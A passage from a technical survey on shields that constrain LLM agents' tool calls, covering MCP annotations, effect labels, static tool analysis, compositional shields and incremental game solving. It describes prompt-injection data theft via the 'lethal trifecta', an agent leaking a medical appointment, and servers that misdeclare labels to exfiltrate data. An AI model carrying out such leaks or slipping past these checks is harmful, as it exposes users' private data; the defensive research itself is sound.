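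In March 2026 the Model Context Protocol project counted five open proposals for richer annotations, including one on trust and sensitivity that GitHub and OpenAI wrote together. Its interest group on annotations later listed six in its charter. Several of the proposals aim to help clients spot what the software developer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An attacker who plants instructions in a web page or email can steal data from an agent that has all three. One reader of Willison's newsletter suggested labelling tools by these properties and never allowing all three in one tainted run.

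That suggestion can be written as a parametric shield. Its state records whether the agent has seen private data and whether it has seen untrusted content, and the shield blocks `send` only once the agent has seen both. This is more permissive than Rule 1, which blocks sending as soon as the agent has read the records, and it is safe only if the operator trusts the agent not to leak data by mistake.

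Model Context Protocol also classifies each proposal as a hint or a contract. A proposal is a contract if its value depends on the annotation being true, as the value of an effect label does. Enforcement of a contract belongs in another layer, such as the one that authorizes calls.

### Making labels compulsory

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the optional hints with required tags. A server would have to state at least what each tool can do (read, write, execute and so on), whether its data is confidential, and whether its output is verified or untrusted. The client could then block confidential data from flowing into any tool tagged as writing externally. If a tag's value is "unsure", the client asks the user. A parametric shield could handle "unsure" without asking by including the effect in the label.

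Their example is a calendar agent that can list and update events and send email. A user schedules a sensitive medical appointment that clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the appointment in its email to colleagues, with no attacker involved. A shield built on the trifecta would miss this leak, because the agent has seen no untrusted content. Rule 1 would prevent it if the shield counted colleagues as outsiders.

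Doshi and colleagues derive two requirements for this agent. An email must not contain information private to someone other than its recipient, and the agent must email every attendee immediately after each update. One policy they suggest for the first requirement is to block all email once the agent has listed the events. Under that policy and the second requirement, an agent that lists the events and then updates one would have to send an email that it may not send. The shield computation would detect this conflict, and the shield would block updates after a listing, just as it blocks `open_link` when nothing can close the link. The agent would be safe but unable to do its job, so the operator would need another core action, such as an email from a fixed template.

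Doshi and colleagues tested the idea in Alloy, a language for describing systems whose analyzer searches every possible run up to a chosen length. Without the policies, the analyzer quickly found runs that leaked private data. With them, it found none, and useful runs remained, such as creating an event, rescheduling it and emailing the participants. Unlike a winning region, which covers runs of any length, this result covers only runs up to the chosen length. The researchers had not yet built software that enforces the tags on a working agent.

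A required tag can still be false. For third-party tools, Doshi and colleagues suggest using only trusted vendors or requiring certification, and hope that some tags can eventually be checked against the tool's code.

### Deriving labels from code

*Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype, built by researchers at Brown University, that does part of this. It uses static analysis, which examines a program without running it and considers every path it could take. The analyzer looks for calls to library functions that write files or open network connections and summarises what it finds in a "synopsis". The synopsis of a file-writing tool might record that text the agent passes in can reach both the disk and the network.

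The analyzer can find effects that a tool's description omits. One test tool is described as writing text to a file, but it also sends the length of the text to a metrics service. The analyzer finds the network connection because it examines the code and ignores the description.

An analysis that considers every execution path finds all the effects a tool might have, as a sound label requires, and often some that the tool never has in practice. But it can't distinguish harmless uses of an effect from harmful ones. For example, a tool that writes to whatever file path the agent gives it could overwrite a system file, so under a policy that limits writing to the project folder, the client would have to reject the tool entirely.

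Adam and colleagues therefore ask developers to wrap each file or network operation in its own small sandbox. The client sends limits with each call, such as "write only in this folder" or "no network". A second analysis checks that the developer has wrapped every such operation and that no code can alter the limits on the way to the sandbox. A shield's label for a tool can then vary from call to call. If the sandbox cuts off the network, the operator can remove `send` from the label for that call, so a tainted agent can still use the tool to edit a local file.

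The experiment compared four kinds of protection on three tasks. Each task had a normal version, which the protection should allow, and a harmful one, which it should block. In one task, the agent copies a configuration file into a project and publishes the project on GitHub. In the harmful version, the file contains a secret key.

| Protection | Normal versions allowed | Harmful versions blocked |
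|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One fixed sandbox around the whole server | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Code analysis and small sandboxes | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Adam and colleagues call these results preliminary. They chose the three tasks themselves and replayed recorded sessions, so the experiment shows that the design can work but not how often it would fail in ordinary use. They also assumed that a perfect source supplied the right policy for each call.

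The prototype analyses only tools written in Rust, a language whose strict rules make effects easier to trace. Many tool servers use Python or JavaScript, where the analysis would have to reject more harmless tools to remain reliable. It also can't analyze what happens inside a shell command, a database or a web service. The network limits work by domain name, so the client can't permit reading posts on a social media site while forbidding new ones. The analysis also doesn't show which files are confidential. For the office agent, it could find a file read, but the operator would still have to say which folders hold customer records.

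The operator also needs proof that the server is running the code that the developer analysed. Adam and colleagues call for remote attestation, in which security hardware on the server signs a statement of which program is running. Without it, a server could send the synopsis of the analysed tool and run a different one. The prototype includes the analyzer, the sandbox library and a modified client, but not yet attestation. Their threat model covers careless developers but excludes tampering with the server's machine or operating system.

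### Bounds that tighten at runtime

A sound label is an upper bound on what a tool can do, and an operator who learns more about the tool may be able to shorten the label. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar method for physical machines whose behavior nobody knows exactly in advance. An expert proves once, before the machine runs, that the shield is safe for any values of the unknown quantities within certain bounds. While the machine runs, its measurements tighten the bounds, and the shield allows more without a new proof.

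One of their examples is a train that must stop before a certain point. The driver or a learned controller commands an acceleration u, but the train's actual acceleration is θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown. If B is the strongest braking command, the shield can count on a braking rate of only θ_min·B − φ_max, using the lowest possible θ and the highest possible φ. From speed v the train then needs a distance of

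v² / 2(θ_min·B − φ_max)

to stop. For example, take a speed of 20 metres per second and B = 1 metre per second squared. If the shield knows only that θ is at least 0.8 and φ at most 0.2, it must allow 333 metres for braking. Once measurements show that θ is at least 0.95 and φ at most 0.05, it can allow 222 metres, so the train may keep its speed for longer.

Feng and colleagues require that tighter bounds never turn a safe state into an unsafe one. They say their four case studies demonstrate the method's safety and cover kinds of uncertainty that earlier methods could not handle. They also had agents learn when to use their "safety budget", the limited chance of error they are allowed when drawing conclusions from noisy measurements.

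Two parts of this carry over to tools. The operator can prove the shield safe once for all labels and fill in the labels later, as in the derivation above. The requirement about tighter bounds also holds, because the winning region depends only on the core tools. Removing an effect from a label can make the shield allow more calls, but it never moves the agent's current state out of the region.

The statistics from the train example do not carry over to tools. In that example, θ and φ stay the same throughout the journey and the measurement noise follows a known distribution, so each measurement helps predict the next second. A tool that has not sent data out in 300 calls may still do so in the next one. Even if the calls were independent and all alike, 300 calls without data being sent out would show only that the chance of sending was below about 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.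 A shield that must prevent every leak needs that chance to be zero, and a malicious server can wait for a call that contains data worth stealing.

Feng and colleagues also handle the slope of the track, which is unknown and varies along the route. They assume a limit on how quickly the slope can change, so a bound measured at one place loosens gradually as the train moves on. A tool's behavior has no similar limit, because its developer can replace all of its code between two calls.

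Observation can add an effect to a tool's label but never remove one. If monitoring shows that `post_webhook` sends data out, the operator should add `send` at once. To remove `send`, the operator needs evidence that covers every possible call, such as code analysis with attestation or a sandbox without network access. Adding an effect during a task also means that the shield's record of earlier calls may be wrong. If a tool turns out to have the effect `read`, the shield should treat any agent that has already called it as tainted.

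## Building a shield from one part per server

With effect labels, an operator can admit a new tool with one lookup, but a new rule may still require recomputing the whole table. New servers tend to require new rules. For example, a company that connects its agent to a payment service will want rules about payments. Instead of one large shield, the operator can compute a small shield, or part, for each rule or server and combine the parts when a server connects. Combining them needs some care, because two parts that each always allow the agent at least one call can together block every call.

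### One computation per rule

Corsi and colleagues designed their method for robots that discover obstacles as they move, so the rules in force change while the robot runs. The operator lists a finite number of basic rules in advance. Each rule requires the system to stay within a set of safe states, and at any moment some selection of the rules is in force.

With n basic rules there are 2ⁿ selections, so preparing a shield for every selection of 20 rules would take over a million computations. Computing a shield from scratch whenever the selection changes would delay the agent each time. Corsi and colleagues divide the work. Before the agent starts, a program computes the maximally permissive, non-blocking shield for each basic rule alone, which takes 20 computations for 20 rules. While the agent runs, the program combines the shields of the rules in force in two steps:

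1. It intersects the shields, so that a call stays allowed in a state only if every shield allows it there.
2. It prunes the result. It removes each state that has no allowed call left, then each call that could lead to a removed state, and repeats until nothing changes.

Pruning runs the same loop that computes a winning region, but runs it on a model in which every call that the intersection blocks counts as a violation.

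Let C_G and C_H be the maximally permissive shields for two rules G and H. Corsi and colleagues prove that a non-blocking controller keeps both rules exactly when, in every state s, it permits only calls in

C_G(s) ∩ C_H(s).

A non-blocking controller that permits only calls both shields allow keeps both rules, because each shield enforces one of them. Conversely, any non-blocking controller that keeps both rules also keeps G, so it permits only what C_G permits, because C_G is maximally permissive. The same holds for H. Pruning finds the largest non-blocking controller inside the intersection. This controller is therefore the maximally permissive shield for both rules. Computing the shield from scratch on the same model would give the same result.

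The office agent's two rules are easy to combine. The shield for Rule 1 alone blocks only `send_external`, and only in tainted states. The shield for Rule 2 alone allows only `close_link` when one call is left, and everything otherwise. Intersecting them gives the table of 20 allowed combinations from the first example. Pruning removes nothing, because both shields allow `close_link` in every state.

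### A payment under legal hold

The next example is also invented. An accounting agent has three tools. `pay` transfers money, `write_log` adds an entry to the payment log, and `wait` does nothing. Two departments have each set a rule:

- The logging rule, from the finance department: straight after each payment, the agent writes a log entry.
- The hold rule, from the lawyers: while a legal hold is in force, the agent writes nothing to the log. A legal hold is an order to preserve records for a court case, and these lawyers want the log frozen as it is.

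In linear temporal logic, the rules are:

G(`pay` → X `write_log`)

G(`hold` → ¬`write_log`)

The state records whether a hold is in force and whether the agent owes a log entry. The lawyers impose or lift a hold only when the agent owes no entry. As before, an idle agent counts as calling `wait`.

| State | Logging part allows | Hold part allows | Both allow | After pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
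| No hold, nothing owed | all three | all three | all three | all three |
| No hold, entry owed | `write_log` | all three | `write_log` | `write_log` |
| Hold, nothing owed | all three | `pay`, `wait` | `pay`, `wait` | `wait` |
| Hold, entry owed | `write_log` | `pay`, `wait` | none | state removed |

Each part is non-blocking on its own, but their intersection lets the agent pay under a hold, and the agent then owes an entry that it may not write. Pruning removes that state, and then removes `pay` from the state that leads to it. The combined shield therefore forbids paying under a hold, although neither department wrote such a rule.

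If a checkpoint consults each rule in turn and blocks any call that a rule forbids, it performs the intersection but not the pruning. It would let the payment through and then block every later call.

The result also depends on when a hold can begin. If the lawyers could impose one at any moment, a payment made without a hold could also end in the removed state. Pruning would then delete `pay` even when no hold is in place, and the agent could never pay anyone. The company would have to impose holds only between payments or relax one of the rules.

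### What the method cost on a robot

Corsi and colleagues tested the method on a simulated wheeled robot that can see only a small square around itself. They divided the square into a grid and made "avoid this cell" a basic rule for each cell. Even the coarsest grid has 400 cells, so preparing a shield for every possible arrangement of obstacles would take 2⁴⁰⁰ computations. Computing one shield per cell instead took minutes on a personal computer.

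| Cell width (the square is 2 wide) | Building the model | Computing the basic shields |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2 min 12 s | 1 min |
| 0.08 | 4 min 40 s | 2 min 35 s |
| 0.06 | 9 min 35 s | 9 min 25 s |

They then ran the robot on 70 random navigation tasks. Combining the shields took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step on average. Computing each shield from scratch was almost always slower, taking up to five times as long on the finest grid. Pruning is faster because the intersection has already removed many calls, so each round has fewer outcomes to examine and the loop tends to need fewer rounds.

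The upper end of that range is far too slow for the robot, which chooses a new action every tenth of a second. An agent that combines its parts only when a server connects can easily wait a few seconds. The robot never hit an obstacle, but it sometimes got stuck, because a non-blocking shield guarantees that some action is allowed, but not that any allowed action makes progress. Corsi and colleagues also give a rule for switching from one shield to the next while the robot is moving.

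### From new rules to new tools

The theorem applies only to shields for the same system, with the same states, actions and outcomes, though their rules may differ. A new server adds actions and often state variables, so the theorem doesn't cover it directly. The extension below is an elementary derivation and does not come from a published paper.

Suppose each part tracks its own variables and models the outcomes of its own tools. To intersect the parts, the operator must extend each one with entries for every other server's tools. The simplest choice is to give those tools the same entries as `wait`. Calling them does change the state, because a call to any server counts toward Rule 2's limit.

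This assumes that another server's tool affects a part's variables exactly as `wait` does. If that holds, the part's winning region doesn't change, by the earlier results on added tools. The extended part is still the maximally permissive, non-blocking shield for its rule over the longer list of tools. Once the operator has extended every part this way, all the parts describe the same system, and the theorem of Corsi and colleagues applies.

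The assumption can fail without any visible error. Suppose the office agent connects to a second storage server with a tool called `share_folder`, which also creates public links. If the operator gives `share_folder` the entries of `wait` in the part for Rule 2, the agent can open a link without starting the count, and the link can stay open permanently. The operator has to put `share_folder` on that part's own list and recompute the part. The other parts need recomputing only if the tool touches their variables too. The operator can tell which part has to change from the tool's effect label, which contains `open`.

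### When parts compete for the same call

Two parts can conflict even if their servers are unrelated, because the agent makes one call at a time. Suppose an agent must follow both Rule 2 and the logging rule. It has opened a link and must close it within its next two calls. If it now pays an invoice, its next call must be `close_link` to meet the deadline and must also be `write_log` to record the payment. Pruning removes that state, so the combined shield blocks `pay` while a link is open.

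Parts that only forbid actions need no pruning when combined with each other. The parts for Rule 1 and the hold rule, for example, both allow `wait` in every state, so `wait` stays in every row of their intersection. The same holds for any number of such parts. An operator can therefore combine them across servers by checking each proposed call against each part.

A conflict can arise only if at least one part sometimes requires a particular call, as the logging part requires `write_log`. A part that only forbids calls needs to be included in the pruning only if it sometimes blocks a call that another part requires. The hold part must be included because it blocks `write_log`. The part for Rule 1 never blocks `write_log` or `close_link`, so the operator can leave it out of the pruning and intersect it afterwards.

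Leaving parts out of pruning matters because pruning works on combinations of the parts' states. Ten parts with six states each have 60 states in total, but 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, combinations. If many parts require particular calls, pruning can use up the computation saved by building small parts.

### Machines joining a factory

Control engineers faced a similar problem in factories. They compute programs called supervisors, which enable or disable events such as starting a machine. A method from the 1980s computes one supervisor per rule. In *Controle Supervisório Modular de Sistemas de Manufatura* (2002), de Queiroz and Cury made the supervisors smaller by modelling, for each rule, only the machines whose events the rule mentions. One of their examples has four independent groups of machines and two rules. Each rule affects two groups, so each supervisor models only those two, and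 one group appears in neither model.

An operator can use the same approach to work out which parts to compute when a server connects. The logging rule involves the payment server and the server that keeps the log, while the hold rule involves only the log. If the company adds a calendar server and no rule involves it, no part has to change, provided the calendar's tools affect the other parts' variables only as `wait` does.

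De Queiroz and Cury show that the small supervisors together do exactly what one supervisor for the whole plant would do, provided they don't conflict. Supervisors conflict if they all accept some unfinished sequence of events, but no continuation of it counts as complete for all of them. Requiring that they don't conflict is stricter than requiring non-blocking, because the agent must also be able to finish its task.

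Supervisors that are compatible in pairs can still conflict as a group. De Queiroz and Cury give an example with three supervisors that all accept the same opening event. After it, one accepts only β or γ, another only γ or μ, and the last only μ or β. Any two of them accept a common event, but no event is acceptable to all three. An operator who tests a new server's part against each existing part could miss such a conflict. The test has to cover all the parts together, which brings back the large model that the method was meant to avoid.

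*Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular Supervisors* (2020) describes a repair for supervisors that conflict. It keeps the existing supervisors and adds a coordinator, an extra supervisor that makes the whole set non-blocking and maximally permissive again. For the accounting agent, the coordinator would only have to forbid `pay` under a hold. The operator could install it as one more part and remove it when the payment server disconnects, without changing the logging part or the hold part.

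*Supervisory Control of Modular Discrete-Event Systems under Partial Observation* (Komenda and Masopust, 2023) reviews several conditions under which engineers can skip the test for conflicts. One result applies to rules that can be split into separate rules for each module of a plant, and that the plant can break only by doing something. For such rules, if the supervisors can disable every event that modules share, the small supervisors together are maximally permissive. A shield can block any tool call, so an agent seems to meet the condition on shared events.

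The payment example shows why the operator still needs to prune. In that theory, a plant that stops has broken no such rule, so an agent that pays under a hold and then halts is acceptable. But an agent that halts after paying breaks the logging rule, because idling counts as a call.

Komenda and Masopust's own result concerns supervisors that cannot observe every event. They prove that small supervisors of a standard cautious type still match a single large one if they can observe every event that modules share. An agent's calls all pass through the checkpoint, so the parts can record them. But if an accountant adds a log entry by hand, the logging part doesn't record it and may require a second entry.

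They also mention research on plants in which the number of modules can rise and fall without limit. This research requires all the modules to have the same structure, as in a fleet of identical robots, so it would help with many copies of one tool server but not with servers from different companies.

### Assumptions in a fixed order

Sometimes a part can enforce its rule only if it can rely on other parts. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, by Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, gives the example of a line of cars. Each car's shield has access only to that car's speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them, and should prevent the car from hitting the one ahead. No such shield exists for any car except the rearmost, because a car might be hit from behind, and a damaged car cannot be sure of avoiding the car ahead.

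Each shield can assume that the car behind will not cause a crash, because that car's shield guarantees it. Circular reasoning would be unsound, so Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling number the agents and let each rely only on guarantees from lower-numbered agents. They prove that if every agent keeps its guarantee under those assumptions, and the combined shield exists, then the combined shield enforces the rule for the whole system.

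Computing separate shields takes much less time than computing one joint shield. For three cars, Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling stopped computing the joint shield after 12 hours, when it was less than 3 per cent complete. When they cut the largest permitted gap between cars from 200 to 50, the joint shield took 78 minutes and the separate shields took 3 seconds. With the full gap, one car's shield took 6.5 seconds, and they reused it for all nine controlled cars in a line of ten.

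Another test used a simulated chemical plant in which ten units pass material to one another. The shield for a unit that supplies a customer can guarantee that the unit stays stocked only by assuming that the units feeding it never run dry. With these assumptions in place, computing the separate shields took less than a second, while computing a joint shield was infeasible.

Separate shields may allow fewer actions than a joint one, because a joint shield can let agents coordinate. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling wrote the guarantees by hand and call finding them "an art". Both their systems had a natural order, with cars in a line and material flowing from one unit to the next.

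Tool servers have no such order, and each part needs the other servers' tools not to change its variables. The operator can avoid circular reasoning by splitting each part's job in two. Each part first guarantees, without assuming anything, that it will block any of its server's calls that could affect another part's variables. It can then rely on these guarantees when enforcing its own rule. This ordering is derived from the theorem and does not appear in the paper. The guarantees depend on the effect labels being accurate.

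The condition that the combined shield exists also matters more for tools than for cars. All the cars in the line can brake or accelerate at the same moment, so their shields never compete for a turn. An agent with several servers can make only one call at a time, so the operator must still prune.

*Compositional Synthesis of Modular Systems* (Finkbeiner and Passing, 2021) gives an algorithm that computes the guarantees automatically. In its example, two factory robots use the same crossing and must neither collide nor wait forever. Neither robot can ensure this alone. If one guarantees that it will give way and the other that it will not block the crossing, each can meet its own requirements. The algorithm searches for such guarantees together with the robots' strategies, starting with small guarantees and trying larger ones only if necessary. It was much faster than the methods it was compared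 with when small guarantees sufficed, and added little work otherwise.

The commitments act as a contract. If one robot gets new duties, the engineers compute a new strategy for it alone, and the other robot's strategy stays valid as long as the new strategy keeps the contract. An operator could treat a server update the same way. If the storage provider rewrites `close_link`, the operator recomputes the part for Rule 2 and keeps the payment parts, provided the new part still blocks storage calls that could affect the payment log. The operator must then prune again, because the new part may require different calls.

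### Data that passes between servers

Rule 1 can't be divided between servers. Suppose one server offers `read_records` and another offers `send_external`. The data passes from one to the other through the language model's context, so neither server has a record of the transfer.

If the two servers' parts share no information, the email part must decide whether to allow a message without knowing what the agent has read. If the records part allows a read and the email part later allows a message, the agent can send the records out. One of the parts must therefore always block its tool. The shield would be safe, but the agent could never both read records and send messages, even if it sent the messages first.

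For Rule 1, the operator needs a single part that covers every server and records whether the agent has read confidential data. This part has only two states, clean and tainted, however many servers connect. It uses each tool's effect label to update the state and decide on the call.

Such flows account for many known weaknesses in agents. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of 20 open-source agent applications in which 302 of 365 confirmed vulnerabilities needed more than one tool.

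### Combining policies so that they only tighten

Schneider and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, propose a system called the Dynamic Security Control Compositor. Every tool carries a policy that states, among other things:

- the most sensitive data the tool handles, on a scale of Public, Internal, Confidential and Restricted
- whether its data may leave the organization
- whether it sends data out
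- the network zones in which it may run
- the longest session it allows.

When an agent asks to start a session with a set of tools, the Compositor merges their policies and takes the strictest value of each item. The session gets the highest sensitivity, the shortest time limit and only the network zones that all the tools share. The Compositor rejects the session if no zone is common to all the tools, or if the set mixes sensitive data with a tool that sends data out. As with the three supervisors, checking the tools in pairs can miss a conflict. Tools limited to zones {A, B}, {B, C} and {A, C} share a zone two at a time, but no zone is common to all three.

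Adding a tool can only tighten the merged policy, so a reviewer who has approved a set of tools needs to examine only what a new tool adds. For the same reason, a malicious server cannot loosen the restrictions on other tools by declaring a lenient policy. It can still disrupt a session by declaring a very strict one, because its restrictions apply to every other tool.

The Compositor has two modes. In clearance mode, the default, every tool must have clearance for the most sensitive data in the session. In taint mode, a tool with lower clearance may handle sensitive data, but the session keeps the higher label from then on. Schneider and colleagues tried every combination from a catalogue of 32 tools governed by 16 policies.

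| Combinations | Number | Blocked in clearance mode | Blocked in taint mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of policies | 120 | 79.2% | 42.5% |
| Triples of policies | 560 | 95.5% | 60.5% |
| Ordered pairs of tools | 992 | 71.0% | 32.5% |
| Triples of tools | 4,960 | 90.7% | 47.4% |

The rates for tools are lower because several tools can share a policy, and tools with the same policy always combine. In clearance mode, all 25 permitted pairs join policies at the same level of sensitivity. In taint mode, both policies in a permitted pair come from the same group, either the twelve that keep data inside the organization or the three that send public data outside it. The email policy does not combine with any other policy in either mode.

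These percentages are based on combinations on a list, and Schneider and colleagues point out that they depend on how the catalogue spreads its policies across the levels. They do not measure how many real tasks an agent could still complete, but the catalogue suggests that the agent would lose many of them. Most of its tools imitate those of a working coding agent. Reading a file counts as Confidential, running a shell command as Restricted and updating a to-do list as Internal, so a session in clearance mode can include only one of the three. Taint mode permits all three together, but an agent cannot have both the to-do list and a web search in either mode.

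Schneider and colleagues argue that this strictness is justified because staff can notice when the Compositor blocks a harmless workflow and refine the policy responsible, but nobody can undo a leak. They also argue that the system disrupts little work by default, because it permits almost every combination within one level. That argument is weak for agents like the coding agent in their catalogue, whose ordinary tools span all four levels.

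Much of the strictness comes from judging a set of tools before the session starts, regardless of the order in which the agent would use them. The Compositor would not let the office agent start a session with both `read_records` and `send_external`. The shield from the first example allows both tools and blocks `send_external` only after the agent has read the records.

The Compositor's second phase comes closer to that shield. While the session runs, it records the highest sensitivity of any data the agent has touched and whether that data may leave the organization. Schneider and colleagues describe three scenarios. In one, an agent reads public documents and product prices, then queries employee salaries. The query succeeds, but the Compositor blocks the agent's later attempt to upload a file to the cloud. The first phase's rules would have prevented a session with both the database tool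 and the upload tool from starting, so the scenario illustrates the tracking by itself. The scenarios do not test how the tracking performs in use.

Schneider and colleagues suggest dividing a long workflow into smaller sessions to avoid rejections. This is safe only if the data keeps its sensitivity label from one session to the next. Otherwise an agent could save salary figures to a file in one session and upload the file in the next. The Compositor accepts a starting label for each session, and its second phase looks up each file's sensitivity when the agent opens it. The operator therefore has to make sure that files inherit the label of the session that wrote them.

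When the second phase detects a violation, it ends the session and permits no more calls. This is sound for rules that only forbid things, but it would break Rule 2 if a link were open, as would Baheri and Wei's HALT action.

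## Recomputing the shield and what it costs

Each part of a combined shield is computed separately, and can become outdated when a tool is added or rewritten, or when a rule is added. To update it, someone has to describe what the tool can do in each state and restate the rules to cover the tool. A program then builds a game from the rules and descriptions, and solves it to find the winning region. Researchers have studied solving the game most closely, but it probably takes the least work of these four steps for an agent with a few dozen tools.

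### The size of the game

Suppose the operator's model tracks 12 yes-or-no facts, which gives 2¹² = 4,096 states. With 50 tools and three possible outcomes per call, such as success, failure and time-out, the game has

4,096 × 50 × 3 = 614,400 transitions.

| Model | Transitions |
|---|---|
| 12 facts, 50 tools | 614,400 |
| One more tool | 626,688 |
| One more server with 8 tools | 712,704 |
| One more fact | 1,228,800 |
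| 30 facts, 50 tools | about 161 billion |

A new tool that needs no new fact adds 12,288 transitions, or 2 per cent. A new fact doubles the total, adding as many transitions as 50 such tools. The number of transitions a new tool adds therefore depends mainly on whether it needs a new fact, as `schedule_send` needed "a message is pending".

The simple loop for computing the winning region rechecks every remaining state in each round. If each round discarded only one state, the loop would make more than a billion checks on this game. A faster method keeps a count of the calls that are still safe in each state. Whenever the program discards a state, it looks up the transitions into that state. Each of these transitions makes a call unsafe, and if the program hasn't already ruled out that call, it lowers the count for the call's state by one. When a count reaches zero, the program discards that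 state too. It discards each state at most once, so it looks at each transition at most once.

*An O(n^2) Time Algorithm for Alternating Büchi Games* (Chatterjee and Henzinger, 2011) gives the same linear bound for games in which one player tries to force a visit to a target. A safety game is a game of this kind in which the environment tries to force a violation. An ordinary computer should process 614,400 transitions in well under a second.

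Rules about progress take more computation. If the agent must also keep returning to some kind of state, such as one with no unpaid invoices, the result is a Büchi game. Chatterjee and Henzinger lowered the worst-case time bound for solving one from roughly n × m steps to n², where n is the number of positions and m the number of moves. Every pair of state and call counts as a position, because the environment moves there, so the example has 208,896 positions and n² is about 44 billion. Most games need far fewer steps.

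### Building the game from the rules

*Specification and Optimal Reactive Synthesis of Run-time Enforcement Shields* (Pandya and Wakankar, 2020) describes the usual way to turn a written rule into a shield. The operator writes the rule in a formal logic. A program turns it into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that tracks whether a sequence of events has followed the rule so far. A second program runs the winning-region loop on the automaton. The game's states come from the automaton, so a rule that needs a large automaton makes every later step take more computation.

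Two rules that look alike can differ greatly in size. Compare these:

- After reading confidential records, the agent sends nothing outside within the next ten calls.
- After reading confidential records, the agent sends nothing outside on exactly the tenth call.

Under the rule with "within", only the latest reading matters, so the automaton counts down from ten to zero and needs 11 safe states. Under the rule with "exactly", every reading sets its own forbidden moment, so the automaton has to track which of the last ten calls were readings, and that takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. Changing "tenth" to "eleventh" adds one symbol to the formula and doubles the number of states. In the standard worst case for linear temporal logic, the number of states can grow even faster, as 2 to the power of 2ⁿ for a formula of length n.

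Few business rules behave like this. "Authenticate the customer before opening an order" and Rule 1 each need two safe states. Adding a tool also seldom enlarges the automaton. If the operator rewrites Rule 1 to forbid "`send_external` or `post_webhook`", the automaton still has only the states clean and tainted. With effect labels, the operator doesn't have to rewrite the rule.

Programs can avoid listing every transition in larger games by storing sets of states in a compressed form called a binary decision diagram. Pandya and Wakankar's tool, DCSynth, does this and also shrinks each automaton to its smallest equivalent. Corsi and colleagues built their robot's shields with the same kind of diagram. How much the compression saves depends on the rules, so an operator can't count on it.

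### Starting from the old winning region

After the tools change, the program can often reuse its earlier answer. The arguments here follow from the definition of the winning region and do not come from a published paper.

When a server withdraws a tool, the new winning region lies inside the old one, so the program can start discarding states from the old region instead of from all the safe states. It never discards a state in the new region, because each of those states has a call that keeps the agent in that region. The set that remains also meets the condition for a winning region, so it can't be larger than the new region.

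A program that has kept its counts does even less work. It lowers the count by one in each state where the shield allowed the withdrawn tool, then continues only from states whose count has reached zero. A long series of withdrawals takes about as much work in total as one full computation, because discarded states are never added back.

When a server adds a tool, every state in the old winning region stays winning, because the calls that kept the agent safe are still available. The program only has to check the safe states outside that region. Suppose that 3,500 of the 4,096 states were winning, 196 broke a rule, and the other 400 broke no rule but were losing. The program has to examine 400 × 51 × 3 = 61,200 transitions, about a tenth of the new total.

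The recomputation has to start again from all 400 states and discard the losing ones. Growing the old winning region outward, by adding any state from which some call leads back into it, can miss winning states, although it looks quicker. Suppose an agent can take a lock on a shared file, must renew the lock within two calls, and can never release it. With no tool for renewing, every state in which the agent holds the lock is losing. If a server then adds `renew_lock`, the agent can hold the lock forever, so all those states become winning. Growing outward would find none of them, because the agent never gives up the lock and so can't get back to the old region.

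The program can treat a rewritten tool as a withdrawal followed by an addition. If a rule is added and the tools stay the same, the new region again lies inside the old one. This holds even if the rule needs a new fact, which splits each old state into two. The program then starts from both copies of every state in the old region. If a new tool brings its own fact, as `schedule_send` does, the saving disappears and the program should solve the game from the beginning.

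Chatterjee and Henzinger worked out this kind of reuse for Büchi games. They were motivated by design work in which engineers keep adding or removing the system's choices but cannot control the environment. The algorithm gives each state a number, the most moves the system could need to reach a goal state. Removing one of the system's choices can never lower these numbers, so the algorithm continues from the old ones. No number can rise more than n times, so a whole series of removals takes at most about n × m steps. A symmetric version handles additions.

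Neither version handles a mix of additions and removals. *Faster Algorithms for Mean-Payoff Parity Games* (2017) uses a similar removal-only algorithm for games about long-run averages, and leaves open whether a method for both could be as fast. The speed depends on the numbers moving in only one direction, and a server that keeps going offline and coming back moves them both ways. An operator can avoid the problem by storing the solved table for each tool set and looking it up when the same set returns, using the definition hashes to confirm the match.

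*Dynamic Complexity of Parity Games with Bounded Tree-Width* (2016) allows both kinds of change, but it assumes that the graph has a restricted shape and that a largest graph, containing every later one, is known in advance. Nobody can list every tool a server may later offer, but effect labels come close to supplying that largest graph, because the 16 columns of the office agent's table already cover any tool whose effects are in the vocabulary.

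### Strategy templates

A shield's table covers only what the agent must never do. Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, developed a richer record that also covers progress and that a program can adjust after a change. A strategy template consists of three kinds of local instruction:

- never make this move
- make this move only finitely often
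- if play keeps returning to these positions, keep making at least one of these moves.

For a safety rule, only the "never" instructions matter, and they forbid exactly the moves that lead out of the winning region. The template is then the same as the maximally permissive shield and takes linear time to compute.

To add an objective, the program computes a template for it alone and merges its instructions with the existing ones. It then checks for conflicts, such as a position with no permitted move left or one where a required move is also forbidden. If it finds any, it adds a requirement that play eventually stop visiting those positions and recomputes the templates. When an action becomes unavailable, the program marks its moves "never" and runs the same check. If there is no conflict, the old template is still valid and the program doesn't need to solve the game again. Otherwise, it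 solves the game without those moves. For a safety rule, the check amounts to looking for empty rows in the shield's table.

Anand, Nayak and Schmuck tested the method on more than 1,400 games adapted from a competition for synthesis programs. When they added objectives one at a time, their tool took 91 milliseconds on average, against 208 for a leading solver that started afresh each time, and was faster in 97 per cent of cases. When all the objectives were given at the start, it was faster in most games but slower on average (60 milliseconds against 47). The method can miss solutions. In one small example, the merged template leaves no winning position, although every position is in fact winning. This didn't happen in any of the test games.

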